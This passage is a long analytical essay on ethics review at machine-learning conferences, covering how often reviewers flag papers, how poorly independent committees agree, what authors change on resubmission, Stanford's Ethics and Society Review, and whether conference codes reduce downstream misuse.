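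After reviewing several papers on attacks against language models, ACL's 2024 ethics chairs recommended that such research follow the norms of security research, including telling a company about a flaw before publishing it and giving the company time to fix it. This meant comparing the papers with work in a field that has more experience of the problem, rather than with other language papers. The recommendation also applied to everyone, so the burden of changing did not fall on a single author.

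A better standard would call an issue substantial if the paper clearly breaches the code or creates more risk than is normal in the field. Reviewers could report a harmful but common practice to the ethics committee without penalising the paper under review. The committee could then announce a rule for the following year, much as NeurIPS did when it published its list of deprecated datasets.

### How many papers reviewers flag

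The table gives main-track figures for 2021 to 2023 and the closest available figures for 2024 and 2025. The submission total in both 2022 rows comes from NeurIPS's 2023 post.

| Year | Papers flagged | Submissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 265 | 9,122 | 2.91% |
| 2022, as reported that year | 419 | 10,411 | 4.02% |
| 2022, as reported in 2023 | 362 | 10,411 | 3.48% |
| 2023 | 395 | 12,345 | 3.20% |
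| 2024, main and dataset tracks together | 958 | 17,491 | 5.48% |
| 2025 | Not reported | 21,575 | – |

The two posts differ by 57 papers for 2022, and neither explains why. The size of the fall in 2023 depends on which figure is used, but the fall may not mean much anyway. Luccioni and colleagues found 115 flagged papers in 2022 whose reviewer had named no area of concern. The ethics chairs had to check them by hand and found no apparent issue in 103. Removing those 103 from the original 419 lowers the 2022 rate to 3.0%, slightly below the rate for 2023, when reviewers had to name an area.

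The new rule also makes it hard to compare areas of concern between years. The 2023 chairs reported that reviewers had flagged discrimination, bias and fairness at nearly triple the previous year's rate. The count rose from 47 papers to 122, but the chairs overstated the 2023 percentages by dividing that year's counts by the 2022 total of 362. With the correct total of 395, the share rose from 13% to 31%. Some of that increase probably came from reviewers who would have left the area blank under the old rule.

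For 2024, NeurIPS (2024) published only a combined figure for the main and dataset tracks, which was well above the 2023 combined rate of 3.77%. Reviewers flag dataset papers more often, so these papers could account for some of the rise. If reviewers flagged them at the 2023 rate of about 11%, the main-track rate in 2024 was about 4.8%. The main-track rate could have stayed at 3.2% only if the dataset rate had returned to about 25%, its reported level in 2022. Main-track flags therefore probably became more common.

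The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers, up from 377 the year before, but not the number of papers they reviewed. The organizers may have added reviewers because they expected more flags or wanted to give each volunteer less work.

Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, searched ICLR's public reviews and found that the number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Part of the increase must be due to the conference's growth.

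A higher flag rate could mean that research has become riskier, that reviewers are more alert, or that more of them tick the box carelessly. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how often reviewers of the same paper agree on whether to flag it.

### Two committees and 882 papers

In 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs chose 10% of submissions at random and sent each to two independent committees, neither of which knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when authors received their first reviews. One set of committees flagged 23 of these papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

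| | Second committee flagged | Second committee didn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee didn't flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

Some overlap would occur even if the committees flagged papers at random. If the second committees had picked 22 of the 882 papers out of a hat, each paper on the first list would have had a 22 in 882 chance of being picked, or about 2.5%. With 23 papers on that list, the expected overlap is

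*23 × 22 ÷ 882 ≈ 0.6 papers*

The actual overlap was about five times that. Random picks would produce an overlap of three or more only about 2% of the time, so the flags probably weren't pure noise. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only about 13% of the time.

The committees made the same choice on 843 of 882 papers, or 95.6%, but nearly all of these were papers that neither flagged. Two committees that flagged papers at random, at the same rates, would have agreed almost as often, so the overall agreement rate makes flagging look much more consistent than it was.

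Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It compares the agreement two judges reached with the agreement expected by chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. To find the chance agreement here, multiply the committees' flagging rates, multiply the rates at which they didn't flag, and add the results:

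*(23/882 × 22/882) + (859/882 × 860/882) ≈ 0.9503*

Kappa is therefore (0.9558 − 0.9503) ÷ (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11, which means the committees achieved about 11% of the possible improvement in agreement over chance.

Decisions about accepting papers were more consistent than ethics flags. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, compared with an expected 35.1% if they had decided at random, so they did about 35% better than chance on much the same scale. When they chose papers for talks and other special attention, they did about as badly as with ethics flags, at 8% better than chance. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25, and again only three were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that this choice may be more subjective than scoring a paper. The same is probably true of ethics flags.

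The value of 0.11 is imprecise because it depends on few papers. Kappa would have been about 0.02 if the lists had shared one paper and about 0.25 if they had shared six. All of these values indicate weak agreement. Missed problems and false flags both lower kappa, so a low value doesn't show which occurred.

A flag raised by only one reviewer can still be right. One reviewer may know that a dataset's creators have withdrawn it when the others don't. Lone flags were the norm in 2021, when Bengio and colleagues counted only eight papers in the whole conference that more than one reviewer had flagged. In most of the 25 ICLR review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern.

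The experiment took place before NeurIPS adopted its code and its current form, so reviewers may now agree more often. But the conference has more than doubled in size since then. The 2025 program chairs reported recruiting more first-time area chairs and said that rapid growth made it more likely that less experienced people would handle a paper. Repeating the experiment would be the best way to find out whether reviewers agree more often, and the 2021 version shows that this can be done without burdening the whole conference.

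### Disagreement among the specialists

The 2021 conference assigned two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper, and 202 papers got both reviews. For 61% of these, at least one of the two found no ethical issue. Within that group, both found none in 58% of cases and they split in the other 42%. As shares of all the papers with two ethics reviews, this gives:

| Ethics reviewers' view | Calculation | Share |
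|---|---|---|
| Neither saw an issue | 61% × 58% | About 35% |
| One saw an issue and the other didn't | 61% × 42% | About 26% |
| Both saw an issue | 100% − 61% | 39% |

About a third of the flagged papers looked like false alarms to both specialists. Bengio and colleagues mention reviewers who flagged papers they didn't like, for instance because the results were poorly presented.

The specialists agreed on about 74% of papers. The totals imply that each called roughly half of the papers problematic, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.11 for flags, because the specialists saw only papers that someone had already flagged, and kappa tends to be lower for rare events. Even so, selecting papers appears to be a weaker part of the process than judging them.

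When ethics reviewers disagree, the area chair still has to choose between them, perhaps without any training in the subject. One reviewer might find the fundraising team's access rules adequate while another finds the risk of fraud unacceptable, and they can't settle the matter by a vote.

The ethics reviewers disagreed more about whether authors had acknowledged the problem. For 82% of the papers with two ethics reviews, at least one reviewer said the authors hadn't, and in 43% of those cases the other said they had, which is a split on about 35% of the papers. Some answers were also inconsistent. At least one reviewer saw an issue in only about 65% of papers, so for at least 17%, a reviewer said the authors hadn't acknowledged an issue even though both reviewers had ticked the box for no issue. Some reviewers may have marked an issue as unacknowledged because the paper didn't discuss ethics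 at all. Whatever the reason, a clearer form would help.

### Papers that nobody flagged

Late in the 2021 review process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of common datasets that had been withdrawn and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found papers that should have gone to ethics review but had not been flagged. The 2022 organisers ran a similar search, using terms such as "facial recognition", and again found papers with clear ethical issues. Neither team published a count, and a keyword search would miss many problems, so nobody knows how many papers that need ethics review are never flagged.

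The duplicated papers show roughly how much flagging depends on who reviews a paper. The two sets of committees flagged 42 papers in total, but only three were flagged by both, so adding a second committee nearly doubled the number flagged. Many of those flags may have been false, but the three papers flagged by both are unlikely to include all the real problems.

*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) compares ways of organising ethics review. In one, ordinary reviewers flag submissions for a diverse group of experts to examine. The paper accepts that these reviewers will miss some submissions that need closer attention. If they handled ethics themselves, every submission would get some scrutiny, but often from people who lack the expertise or don't want to spend the time.

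Bengio and colleagues recommended a systematic search early in the process, so that papers with common problems would go to ethics review automatically. Such a search works well for withdrawn datasets, because a program can match their names, but less well for misuse. A search for "surveillance" would find a paper on protecting people from cameras but miss one on tracking customers that never uses the word.

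Language models could now flag concerns much better than keywords do, since they can read the whole paper and point to the relevant passage. In 2026 NeurIPS planned an experiment in which reviewers could use an approved model on some of their papers, so confidentiality need not rule this out. Organisers would still need people to check the results, and if a model flagged every paper, those people would have to spend their time dismissing concerns instead of finding them.

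### Few rejections, and the case for teaching

In 2021, the conference accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% overall. These figures don't show that ethics review caused the difference. Some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them, and researchers who handle consent carelessly may also be careless with their experiments.

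Only nine main-track decisions depended directly on ethics: the eight conditional acceptances and the single rejection. An acceptance rate of 16% implies that about 42 flagged papers were accepted. If all eight conditional acceptances were among them, nearly a fifth of the published flagged papers had to be changed on ethical grounds, a larger effect than the single rejection suggests.

Rejections stayed rare in 2022. Poland, Chen and Mackey (2023) report in *NeurIPS 2023 Call for Ethics Reviewers* that NeurIPS rejected two of that year's 10,858 submissions for ethical problems that the authors couldn't fix in time. The authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. At ACL in 2024, authors went on to submit seven of the papers with serious issues for a final decision. The conference considered the authors' responses and the senior area chairs' recommendations,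 then rejected four papers and accepted three.

The NeurIPS chairs defend ethics review by saying it is meant to teach authors, not to stop papers. In many cases in 2021, ethics reviewers only recommended that authors discuss a risk or limitation more fully. Sometimes they wanted more experiments, a different dataset, or limits on distributing the data or code.

Ethics review can be useful even if it stops few papers. Most machine-learning papers don't deserve rejection on ethical grounds, and a conversation with a specialist may improve a researcher's next project as well as the current one. Bengio and colleagues report that some authors found the ethics reviewers' feedback useful and improved their papers substantially.

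However, there is little evidence that authors learned much. They responded to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews (31%). Some who didn't reply may have had nothing to dispute or may have made changes anyway, but many could have ignored the advice. Nishi and colleagues' study of resubmitted ICLR papers gives little reason to assume that authors usually retain what they learn.

Flagging also needs to be reliable even if the purpose of ethics review is to teach. A false flag does less harm if it only leads to unnecessary advice, but when a paper is missed, its authors learn nothing. If another committee would have chosen mostly different papers, the conference is teaching a somewhat arbitrary 3% of its authors. Since authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers, other researchers may not learn from them either.

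The 2026 form fits poorly with the educational aim. Reviewers should flag only concerns serious enough to justify rejection if confirmed, so a team with a modest problem, such as a vague account of who may use its model, probably won't hear from a specialist. This saves ethics reviewers' time and should reduce false alarms, but it excludes many of the authors who could most easily act on the advice. NeurIPS could keep the high threshold for full reviews and let reviewers send smaller questions to a specialist for a short answer. In 2022, participants suggested a similar service for reviewers, with regular office hours where people could explain the purpose of ethics review.

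## After the decision: sanctions, resubmission and earlier review

Suppose the fundraising paper reaches an ethics specialist, who advises the team to verify the identity of everyone who applies for the model. If NeurIPS accepts the paper, the program chairs can make publication conditional on that change. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) describes seven such conditional acceptances at a natural language processing conference. Most of the conditions included clarifying how a study had handled its human subjects. If the chairs reject the paper, the team can submit it elsewhere without changing the access rules. The chairs have different options if a breach is discovered only after publication.

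### What NeurIPS can do about a breach

On the public page for its Code of Ethics, NeurIPS gives an address for reporting violations and reserves the right to reject the presentation of work that violates the code. That right is of little use after the conference. A reader who discovers two years later that a paper used a withdrawn dataset can report it, but the page lists no action against a paper already in the proceedings.

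The longer version in the 2026 handbook also covers investigations after publication. If NeurIPS finds a violation, it may revoke the paper's publication status, remove offenders from the reviewing system, share their identities with sister conferences such as ICLR and ICML, inform their home institutions and impose sanctions at future conferences.

A copy of the handbook's first version printed on 13 April 2026 already lists these penalties. In that version, NeurIPS reserved the right to investigate breaches of the Code of *Conduct*, although the sentence appeared under the Code of Ethics. By the third version, the organisers had changed "Conduct" to "Ethics". The public page still has the shorter text.

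The organisers probably adapted the longer clause from rules against dishonesty. In its policy on language models, NeurIPS (2025) had already reserved the right to investigate breaches of the Code of Conduct after publication and to revoke a paper's status, for example if its authors hadn't checked references generated by a language model. The ethics clause's list of penalties closely matches the one in the handbook's rule on collusion, and even refers to informing "the colluding parties home institutions".

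This origin matters because the clause provides for serious penalties but hardly any procedure. In its handbook, NeurIPS promises to notify people accused of collusion or plagiarism and consider their answers before the program chairs decide. The ethics clause contains no such promise and doesn't specify who will investigate.

NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) sets out a fuller process. The program chairs, or someone they appoint, investigate and recommend a sanction, and the board decides by majority vote. The accused can appeal before the sanction takes effect. Sanctions can include warnings, bans and a report to the police. NeurIPS says this policy expands both codes, but the policy's section on sanctions names only the Code of Conduct, so an author accused of carelessly releasing a dangerous model can't be sure of the same protections.

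The listed penalties also seem too harsh for many breaches that a reader could prove. If a team simply missed the notice that a dataset's creators had withdrawn the data, a published correction might be enough. The chairs could presumably ask for one, since the clause gives only examples of penalties. If they revoked publication, a doctoral student could lose a job, but the preprint and any released model would stay online.

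There seems to be no public case of NeurIPS rejecting or removing a paper for breaching the Code of Ethics, as distinct from plagiarism or collusion. The known rejections on ethical grounds date from 2020 to 2022, before NeurIPS adopted the code, and even then they were rare. Luccioni and colleagues classed 25 of the 31 confirmed problems in 2022 as serious, but recommended rejection or conditional acceptance only for the four they considered severe. For 2023, NeurIPS reported how many papers reviewers had flagged under the new code but not how many the chairs rejected. The closest case elsewhere is probably the Linux kernel paper, though its authors withdrew it.

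The lack of cases is hard to interpret. The power to revoke papers under the code is less than a year old, and an investigation starts only if someone reports a problem or the organisers notice one. NeurIPS also keeps its misconduct investigations confidential, so the public would not learn of a private warning, though a revoked paper would be harder to hide.

### Following flagged papers to the next venue

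Sanctions are irrelevant to most flagged papers, because the conference rejects them or the authors withdraw them, often for reasons unrelated to ethics. In at least one case that Nishi and colleagues read, the reviewer who stressed the ethical problem gave the paper a higher score than the reviewers who didn't flag it. Authors can revise a rejected or withdrawn paper and submit it again.

Nishi and colleagues studied what authors do at that point. They used ICLR because its submissions and reviews are all public. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with an ethics flag, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Because authors often change a paper's title or co-authors, the researchers searched a catalogue of academic work for similar titles, names and abstracts. They found 601 likely matches and kept 446 after reading each pair of papers.

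For each resubmission, they located the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and assigned one of five categories.

| What the authors changed in relation to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording, such as claims, limitations or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
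| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1.1% |

The authors left the flagged methods and procedures unchanged in the first two categories, which make up 370 papers, or 83%. In the other 76, they made changes such as removing identifiers, getting approval from a review board, adding safety evaluations or restricting access to data.

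In the 25 review histories that the researchers read closely, authors often conceded part of an ethical criticism while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left the concession out of the next version. They had little reason to keep it, since the original reviewers no longer had any influence and the new ones might never learn of the criticism. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a resubmitted paper, because these could reveal who wrote it.

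Three authors agreed to interviews. One called the resubmission "mostly similar" to the original, with extra tables and metrics. Another had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". The third accepted several criticisms as "fair points" but considered the main one a matter of presentation. The third author's team had also recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. Authors may therefore change their research substantially between versions without attributing the changes to the ethical criticism.

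### Why 83% is not a failure rate

Authors who ignore a mistaken flag haven't done anything wrong. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in about 35% of the flagged papers they assessed. If the same share of the 446 ICLR flags were mistaken, and none of those led to a change, about 290 papers had a real problem and authors changed the research in 76 of them (26%). At least one NeurIPS reviewer found no issue in 61% of cases. If that share of the ICLR flags were mistaken instead, about 174 papers had a real problem and the share changed rises to 44%. The two conferences differ, so these figures are only illustrations, but even under the second assumption, authors left the research unchanged in more than half of the papers with a real problem.

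Sometimes a reviewer wants only new wording. If a reviewer objects that a paper doesn't mention fraud, adding a paragraph on fraud resolves the objection, but the paper still counts towards the 83%. The 153 papers with new wording and the 76 with changed research total 229, so authors made some relevant change in 51% of cases. Nishi and colleagues chose categories that suit their question, which was whether flags redirect research. The 217 papers with no observable change are better evidence of whether authors respond at all.

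The study also can't show what happened to the other 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some teams may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the strongest response, and the researchers acknowledge that they would have missed it. Other papers may have changed too much to recognise, or may not have had time to reappear, since 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers were for the 2026 conference and the study came out that September. If every missing team had given up because of the flag, flags would have led to a real change for 80% of the 1,857 papers. That figure is implausibly high, but the data don't show how far the true one is from 17%.

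Even 17% may overstate the effect of the flags, because the study had no comparison group. Researchers often add evaluations or collect more data after a rejection, whether or not anyone has raised an ethical concern. If 10% of similar unflagged papers changed in the same ways, the flags would account for only about seven of the 17 percentage points. A stronger study would pair each flagged paper with an unflagged one that had a similar topic and scores, and the people judging the changes wouldn't know which was which. In this study, the four researchers who judged the changes met regularly to align their decisions but didn't report how often they agreed.

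The interviews suggest reasons for the pattern but can't show how common those reasons are, since only three of the 25 invited authors took part. Nishi and colleagues still have good evidence that when a flagged paper reappears, its authors usually haven't visibly changed the research. They can't tell how often ethics review changes research overall, because the 446 don't include the projects it stopped or the papers that ICLR accepted.

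### Carrying a flag forward

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors who resubmit a paper should confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag. These authors would name the type of concern and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the flag. An independent ethics reviewer at the new venue would then assess the concern. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs wouldn't see the earlier reviews or scores, or learn where the authors had submitted the paper before.

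Disclosure would take most authors only a few minutes, but it could do real harm to a team whose paper was flagged by mistake. The team might have to rebut the same baseless suspicion at several conferences, and an ethics reviewer who knows about an earlier flag may be inclined to find a problem. Conferences could avoid most of this by requiring disclosure only if an ethics specialist had confirmed the concern, but then authors wouldn't have to disclose real problems that no specialist had looked at.

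The extra work for conferences looks manageable. About three-quarters of flagged ICLR papers are rejected or withdrawn, which would be roughly 820 of the 1,100 flagged in 2026. If half of those went to the same conference next, and each ethics reviewer took five, the conference would need about 80 more volunteers to give each paper one review. That is about an eighth of the number of ethics reviewers NeurIPS had in 2025.

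Enforcement would be harder, because authors would again be certifying their own compliance. Anyone can look up a flag from ICLR, but reviews of papers that NeurIPS rejected usually stay private. NeurIPS's 2024 integrity policy already allows it to give sister conferences access to reviewers' comments through a secure server to detect collusion and other misconduct. The organisers could use the same system to check disclosures if they widened the policy's purpose. Authors could still avoid the requirement by submitting to a venue outside the arrangement or posting the paper online.

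### Review before the experiments

Carrying a flag forward preserves the concern, but by then the authors have already collected their data and trained their model. Nishi and colleagues therefore also suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission at an early stage, as a condition of submitting the full paper later.

Requiring early review would burden researchers. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, and two hours per team on an early form would have added up to about 43,000 hours, not counting reviewers' time or the projects that never became papers. Teams would have to reveal ideas to possible competitors months before publishing them. They would also have to choose a conference early, which would be difficult because many projects start as an experiment that unexpectedly works. It would be more reasonable to limit the requirement to projects that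 collect personal data or plan to release a high-risk model, although authors would first have to recognise that it applied to them.

Existing ethics committees could do some of this work. *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024) surveyed 22 countries and found that eight require ethics committees to consider the implications of research for society, 13 permit it, and only the United States prohibits it. The survey concerned biomedical research, though, and even committees that are allowed to consider social effects can review only the projects submitted to them.

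*Looking before we leap* (2022), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that many ethics committees lack the time and expertise to assess AI projects. It drew on workshops with 42 people from research institutions and on eight expert interviews. Committee members are often unpaid volunteers, and the report recommends that institutions and funders pay for their work. It also recommends that committees review high-risk projects more than once, for example when researchers collect the data and again when they publish.

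A second review could catch risks that weren't visible in the plan. A team might study how people write appeals for money and discover only later that its model is unusually good at writing them. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, make a related argument about research in general. They think that some researchers treat approval in advance as a "tick box" exercise before the real work, and propose reviewing projects afterwards as well. Researchers would have to keep better records and answer questions about finished work, perhaps after a student had left, but a committee could compare what they did with what they had promised.

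### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) identifies research sponsors and scholarly publishers as the two key groups that vet computing research. Sponsors have the advantage of seeing a plan before the research begins, when the researchers want their funding. Stanford University has used this advantage since 2020 in its Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which assesses the risks that a project poses to society.

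According to Bernstein and colleagues, researchers applying for certain AI grants must include a statement, usually a page or more, on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design applies them. The organisers added the second requirement because researchers in early rounds named risks and then argued that they were unlikely.

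The funder first chooses, based on scientific merit, which proposals it wants to support. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each one. One knows the proposal's broad field and the other brings a different perspective, such as philosophy or history. The panel can clear a proposal with comments or ask the researchers to respond, in writing or at a meeting, until it is satisfied. The funder releases the money only when this process ends. The panel can recommend against funding, but the funder makes the final decision.

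In the first year, the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller ones. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the smaller ones, and three of those ten needed more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panel members raised at least one risk the researchers hadn't mentioned.

One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools might use them to replace teachers, and that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the system with diverse groups of students, and both commitments affected the research itself.

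The result was weaker for a project on sensing stress at work, which employers or repressive governments could use for surveillance. The researchers explained how they would protect the data but not what they would do about later commercial use. The panel passed the proposal after the researchers promised to explain its privacy features, and why these mattered, in every paper. Nishi and colleagues would probably have classed that promise as mainly wording. Early review gives researchers more options, but they may not choose one that changes the technology.

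### How much the Stanford review changed

Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. The interviews suggest a smaller effect so far. Only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a specific change, although one of those four was considering making privacy the project's central question. Another six were at an early stage and expected some influence later. Five reported no change, and the last had already collected the data the panel asked about, so even a review tied to funding can come too late.

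The 58% isn't comparable with the 17% from ICLR, because the Stanford figure comes from researchers' own reports, while Nishi and colleagues compared documents. Some of the Stanford researchers had applied to the programme partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of what people thought or did beforehand. They had also designed the process they were evaluating, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews.

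The organisers of the Stanford review had not checked whether teams kept their promises. They planned to examine each project in its annual grant report and were still arranging this with the funder when they wrote their paper. Without such a check, the review could have the same weakness as a conference rebuttal, because researchers may drop their commitments once they have the funding or acceptance they wanted. A funder is better placed than a conference to follow up, since it often pays in instalments and may receive another application from the same team.

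The review was a modest burden on researchers. One described spending two hours inventing bad uses for the technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. No one interviewed wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they wouldn't have time for a more demanding process. Everyone surveyed was willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those the panel hadn't asked for a response would do so only if they had to. One researcher who did have to respond to the panel called the final round "a little bit like busy work".

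Most survey respondents thought the panel should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but some engineers feared that worries about possible harm would block research on important questions. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several projects. Bernstein and colleagues argue that the review doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers can look for funding elsewhere. That argument would weaken if most funders adopted similar reviews. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that a wider scheme would need clear, published principles.

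The programme has since grown to cover over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, from more than 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. In one, researchers wanted to build a tool to predict which new chemicals are toxic, and an example in the form made them realise that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to monitor its use, but the panel pressed them to go further. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and found the existing guidance inadequate. The ESR then began developing its own framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

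Expanding the scheme would take a lot of expert time. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that a first screening by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals that faculty have to read. Stanford HAI suggested that the National Science Foundation, a major US research funder, add one or two people to existing grant panels, which might take less time than setting up a separate process. The European Union has already run compulsory ethics review on a large scale in its Horizon 2020 research programme. Applicants completed an ethics checklist, and the funder reviewed every proposal it was considering for support, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals*. Proposals that needed full screening went to at least two independent experts.

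Funders can review only the projects that need their money. Company laboratories mostly don't need it, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest tying their review to other resources, such as permission to hire staff or interns. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, similarly urges research leaders to consider a project's consequences earlier. The fundraising team might fall outside all these schemes. Its model and data are public and fine-tuning is cheap, so it could finish the project without asking a funder or an employer for resources.

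## Whether such codes constrain downstream misuse

Suppose the fundraising team finishes its project without a grant, answers the checklist carefully and publishes at NeurIPS. A year later, a fraudster uses the model to impersonate a campaign and steal donations. The team's declarations were all true, but they did not protect the victims.

A code of ethics reduces misuse only if it changes what researchers study, what they release, or who can use what they release. For example, a team planning a model that could write fraudulent appeals might build a detector for them instead, keep the model's weights private, or deny a fraudster's application for access. Acknowledging the risk of fraud in a paper does none of this by itself, though it might prompt someone else to act later.

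### How large an effect to expect

The effect of a code depends on three fractions:

*share of misuse prevented = share of risky work the code reaches in time × share of that work its authors change because of the code × share of the misuse that the change prevents*

Suppose the code reaches half of all risky projects early enough to matter, a tenth of those teams change something because of it, and each change prevents 40% of the misuse of that project's work. The code then prevents 2% of the misuse. These numbers are invented, but the product of three fractions is often small. The tenth also excludes teams that would have restricted their models without the code.

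The calculation wrongly assumes that all projects are equally dangerous. Suppose 99 papers each enable $10,000 of harm a year and one enables $10 million. Halving the harm from ten ordinary papers would prevent less than 0.5% of the total, while halving the harm from the dangerous one would prevent about 45%. The number of authors who changed something because of a code is therefore a poor measure of its effect on misuse unless we also know how dangerous their papers were.

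### Users who never agreed to the code

The NeurIPS code can affect downstream users if it persuades authors to restrict access to their models. It does not bind those users directly, and the people who misuse a model have usually never heard of the code and wouldn't care about it if they had. Most authors release everything, and in those cases the code does not restrict users even indirectly.

A 2025 study in *Nature* by Kalluri and colleagues gives some idea of how research reaches people outside a conference's control. They analysed more than 40,000 computer-vision papers and later patents. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, reports that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold. Nature Asia dates the increase from the 1990s to the 2010s and reports that, in a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents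 extracted data about humans.

These findings are good evidence that computer-vision research contributes to surveillance technology, but they don't measure misuse. Companies patent many things they never build, and an inventor may cite a paper without needing it. Extracting data about humans also includes a lot of harmless work, such as detecting pedestrians so that a car can brake.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied a narrower category of algorithms, such as facial recognition, that could be used to monitor individuals or groups. It noted that people often use even these algorithms for benign purposes, such as tagging friends in photographs. The 90% figure rests on a broader definition and doesn't measure how much computer vision serves repressive governments.

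The fivefold increase is in the number of papers, not their share of the field, so some of it may reflect the growth of computer vision. It also predates the machine-learning conferences' codes, so it gives a rough picture of what happened without them but can't show whether they work. Researchers could repeat the analysis on papers published since 2023, comparing venues that have strict codes with those that have loose ones, although patents take years to appear.

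### Preprints and other venues

A conference can't recall a preprint by rejecting the paper. This is a serious objection to ethics review but a weaker one to the code itself, because authors can read the code before they start their research. A team that knows NeurIPS will ask about safeguards may plan a restricted release from the start. This works only if authors take the code seriously months before the deadline, and there is little evidence on how many do.

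Authors can also take rejected work elsewhere. In the study of resubmitted ICLR papers, most authors who resubmitted had left the research unchanged. A rejection might still reduce misuse, because fewer people will read and build on a less prominent paper. That would help most against casual misusers, since a determined fraudster looking for voice-cloning software doesn't care where its authors published.

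All the leading venues could plausibly adopt similar rules, since conferences have already copied much of one another's wording. Authors would then have less to gain from moving between venues. But the rules would not cover preprint servers, company blogs or software repositories, and a misuser can learn as much from those as from the proceedings.

### Results that others would find anyway

Researchers who publish something dangerous often argue that another team would soon have published it. Even if they are right, delaying publication can reduce harm. In the scenario where the fundraising model attracts new fraudsters, its release adds $160,000 a year in losses. If a rival team will release an equivalent model in six months, holding the first one back until then avoids about $80,000 of those losses. Whether that justifies withholding the model from honest users for six months is a separate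 question.

If five teams each publish because they expect the other four to, each team's justification depends on what the others do. A shared code could help by applying the same restraint to all five, but only if they all intend to publish at venues that enforce it.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* gives the best-known account of when publication helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing can help both. In their account, attackers gain less if they would have learned the same thing elsewhere. Defenders gain more if a good countermeasure exists and they can develop it and get it to the people who need it.

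Shevlane and Dafoe's main claim is that AI researchers had borrowed too much from computer security, where publishing a flaw often favours defence. Once a software company knows about a flaw, it can usually send its customers a patch. There is no equivalent fix for people who receive persuasive fraudulent emails. Banks and email providers might get better at detecting fraud, but that takes longer and works less well. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore argue that nobody should assume openness favours defence in AI research, and that the balance between attack and defence will differ between fields.

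This framework provides no measurements, so it can't settle whether a particular paper does more harm than good. It does show that the argument "others would find it anyway" is incomplete, because it covers only what attackers would have known without the paper. An author also has to ask whether defenders could do anything useful with the paper.

### Poor foresight

A code can't prevent a misuse that nobody foresees. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that some harms of AI research, including wider misuse, are difficult for a single committee to predict. There also isn't much time to correct mistakes. According to the institute's timeline, the first commercial products appeared less than a year after the initial research on generating images from text in 2020 and 2021.

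But poor foresight explains fewer failures than one might think. The institute's examples of controversial research that passed institutional ethics review include image-recognition systems that claimed to identify homosexuality or criminality. A non-specialist could work out how a hostile government might use either. The committees may have approved this research because its later use was outside their remit, and a code that covers later use fixes that gap.

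Prunkl and colleagues make a more modest case for asking authors. Technical researchers know what their method can do and where it fails, so they are well placed to spot possible applications and technical risks, even if they can't predict what society will do with them. But a statement that leaves out the worst risk can give readers a false sense of security, because a reader who sees two minor harms listed may assume that someone has looked for the others.

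### The leverage of prestigious venues

The best argument for conference codes is that researchers badly want to publish at these conferences. A paper at NeurIPS can help a student get a job, which gives the organisers leverage to ask for a licence, a datasheet or an account of who may download a model. USENIX Security has rejected papers for lacking an ethics section, and authors will do a fair amount of work to avoid rejection.

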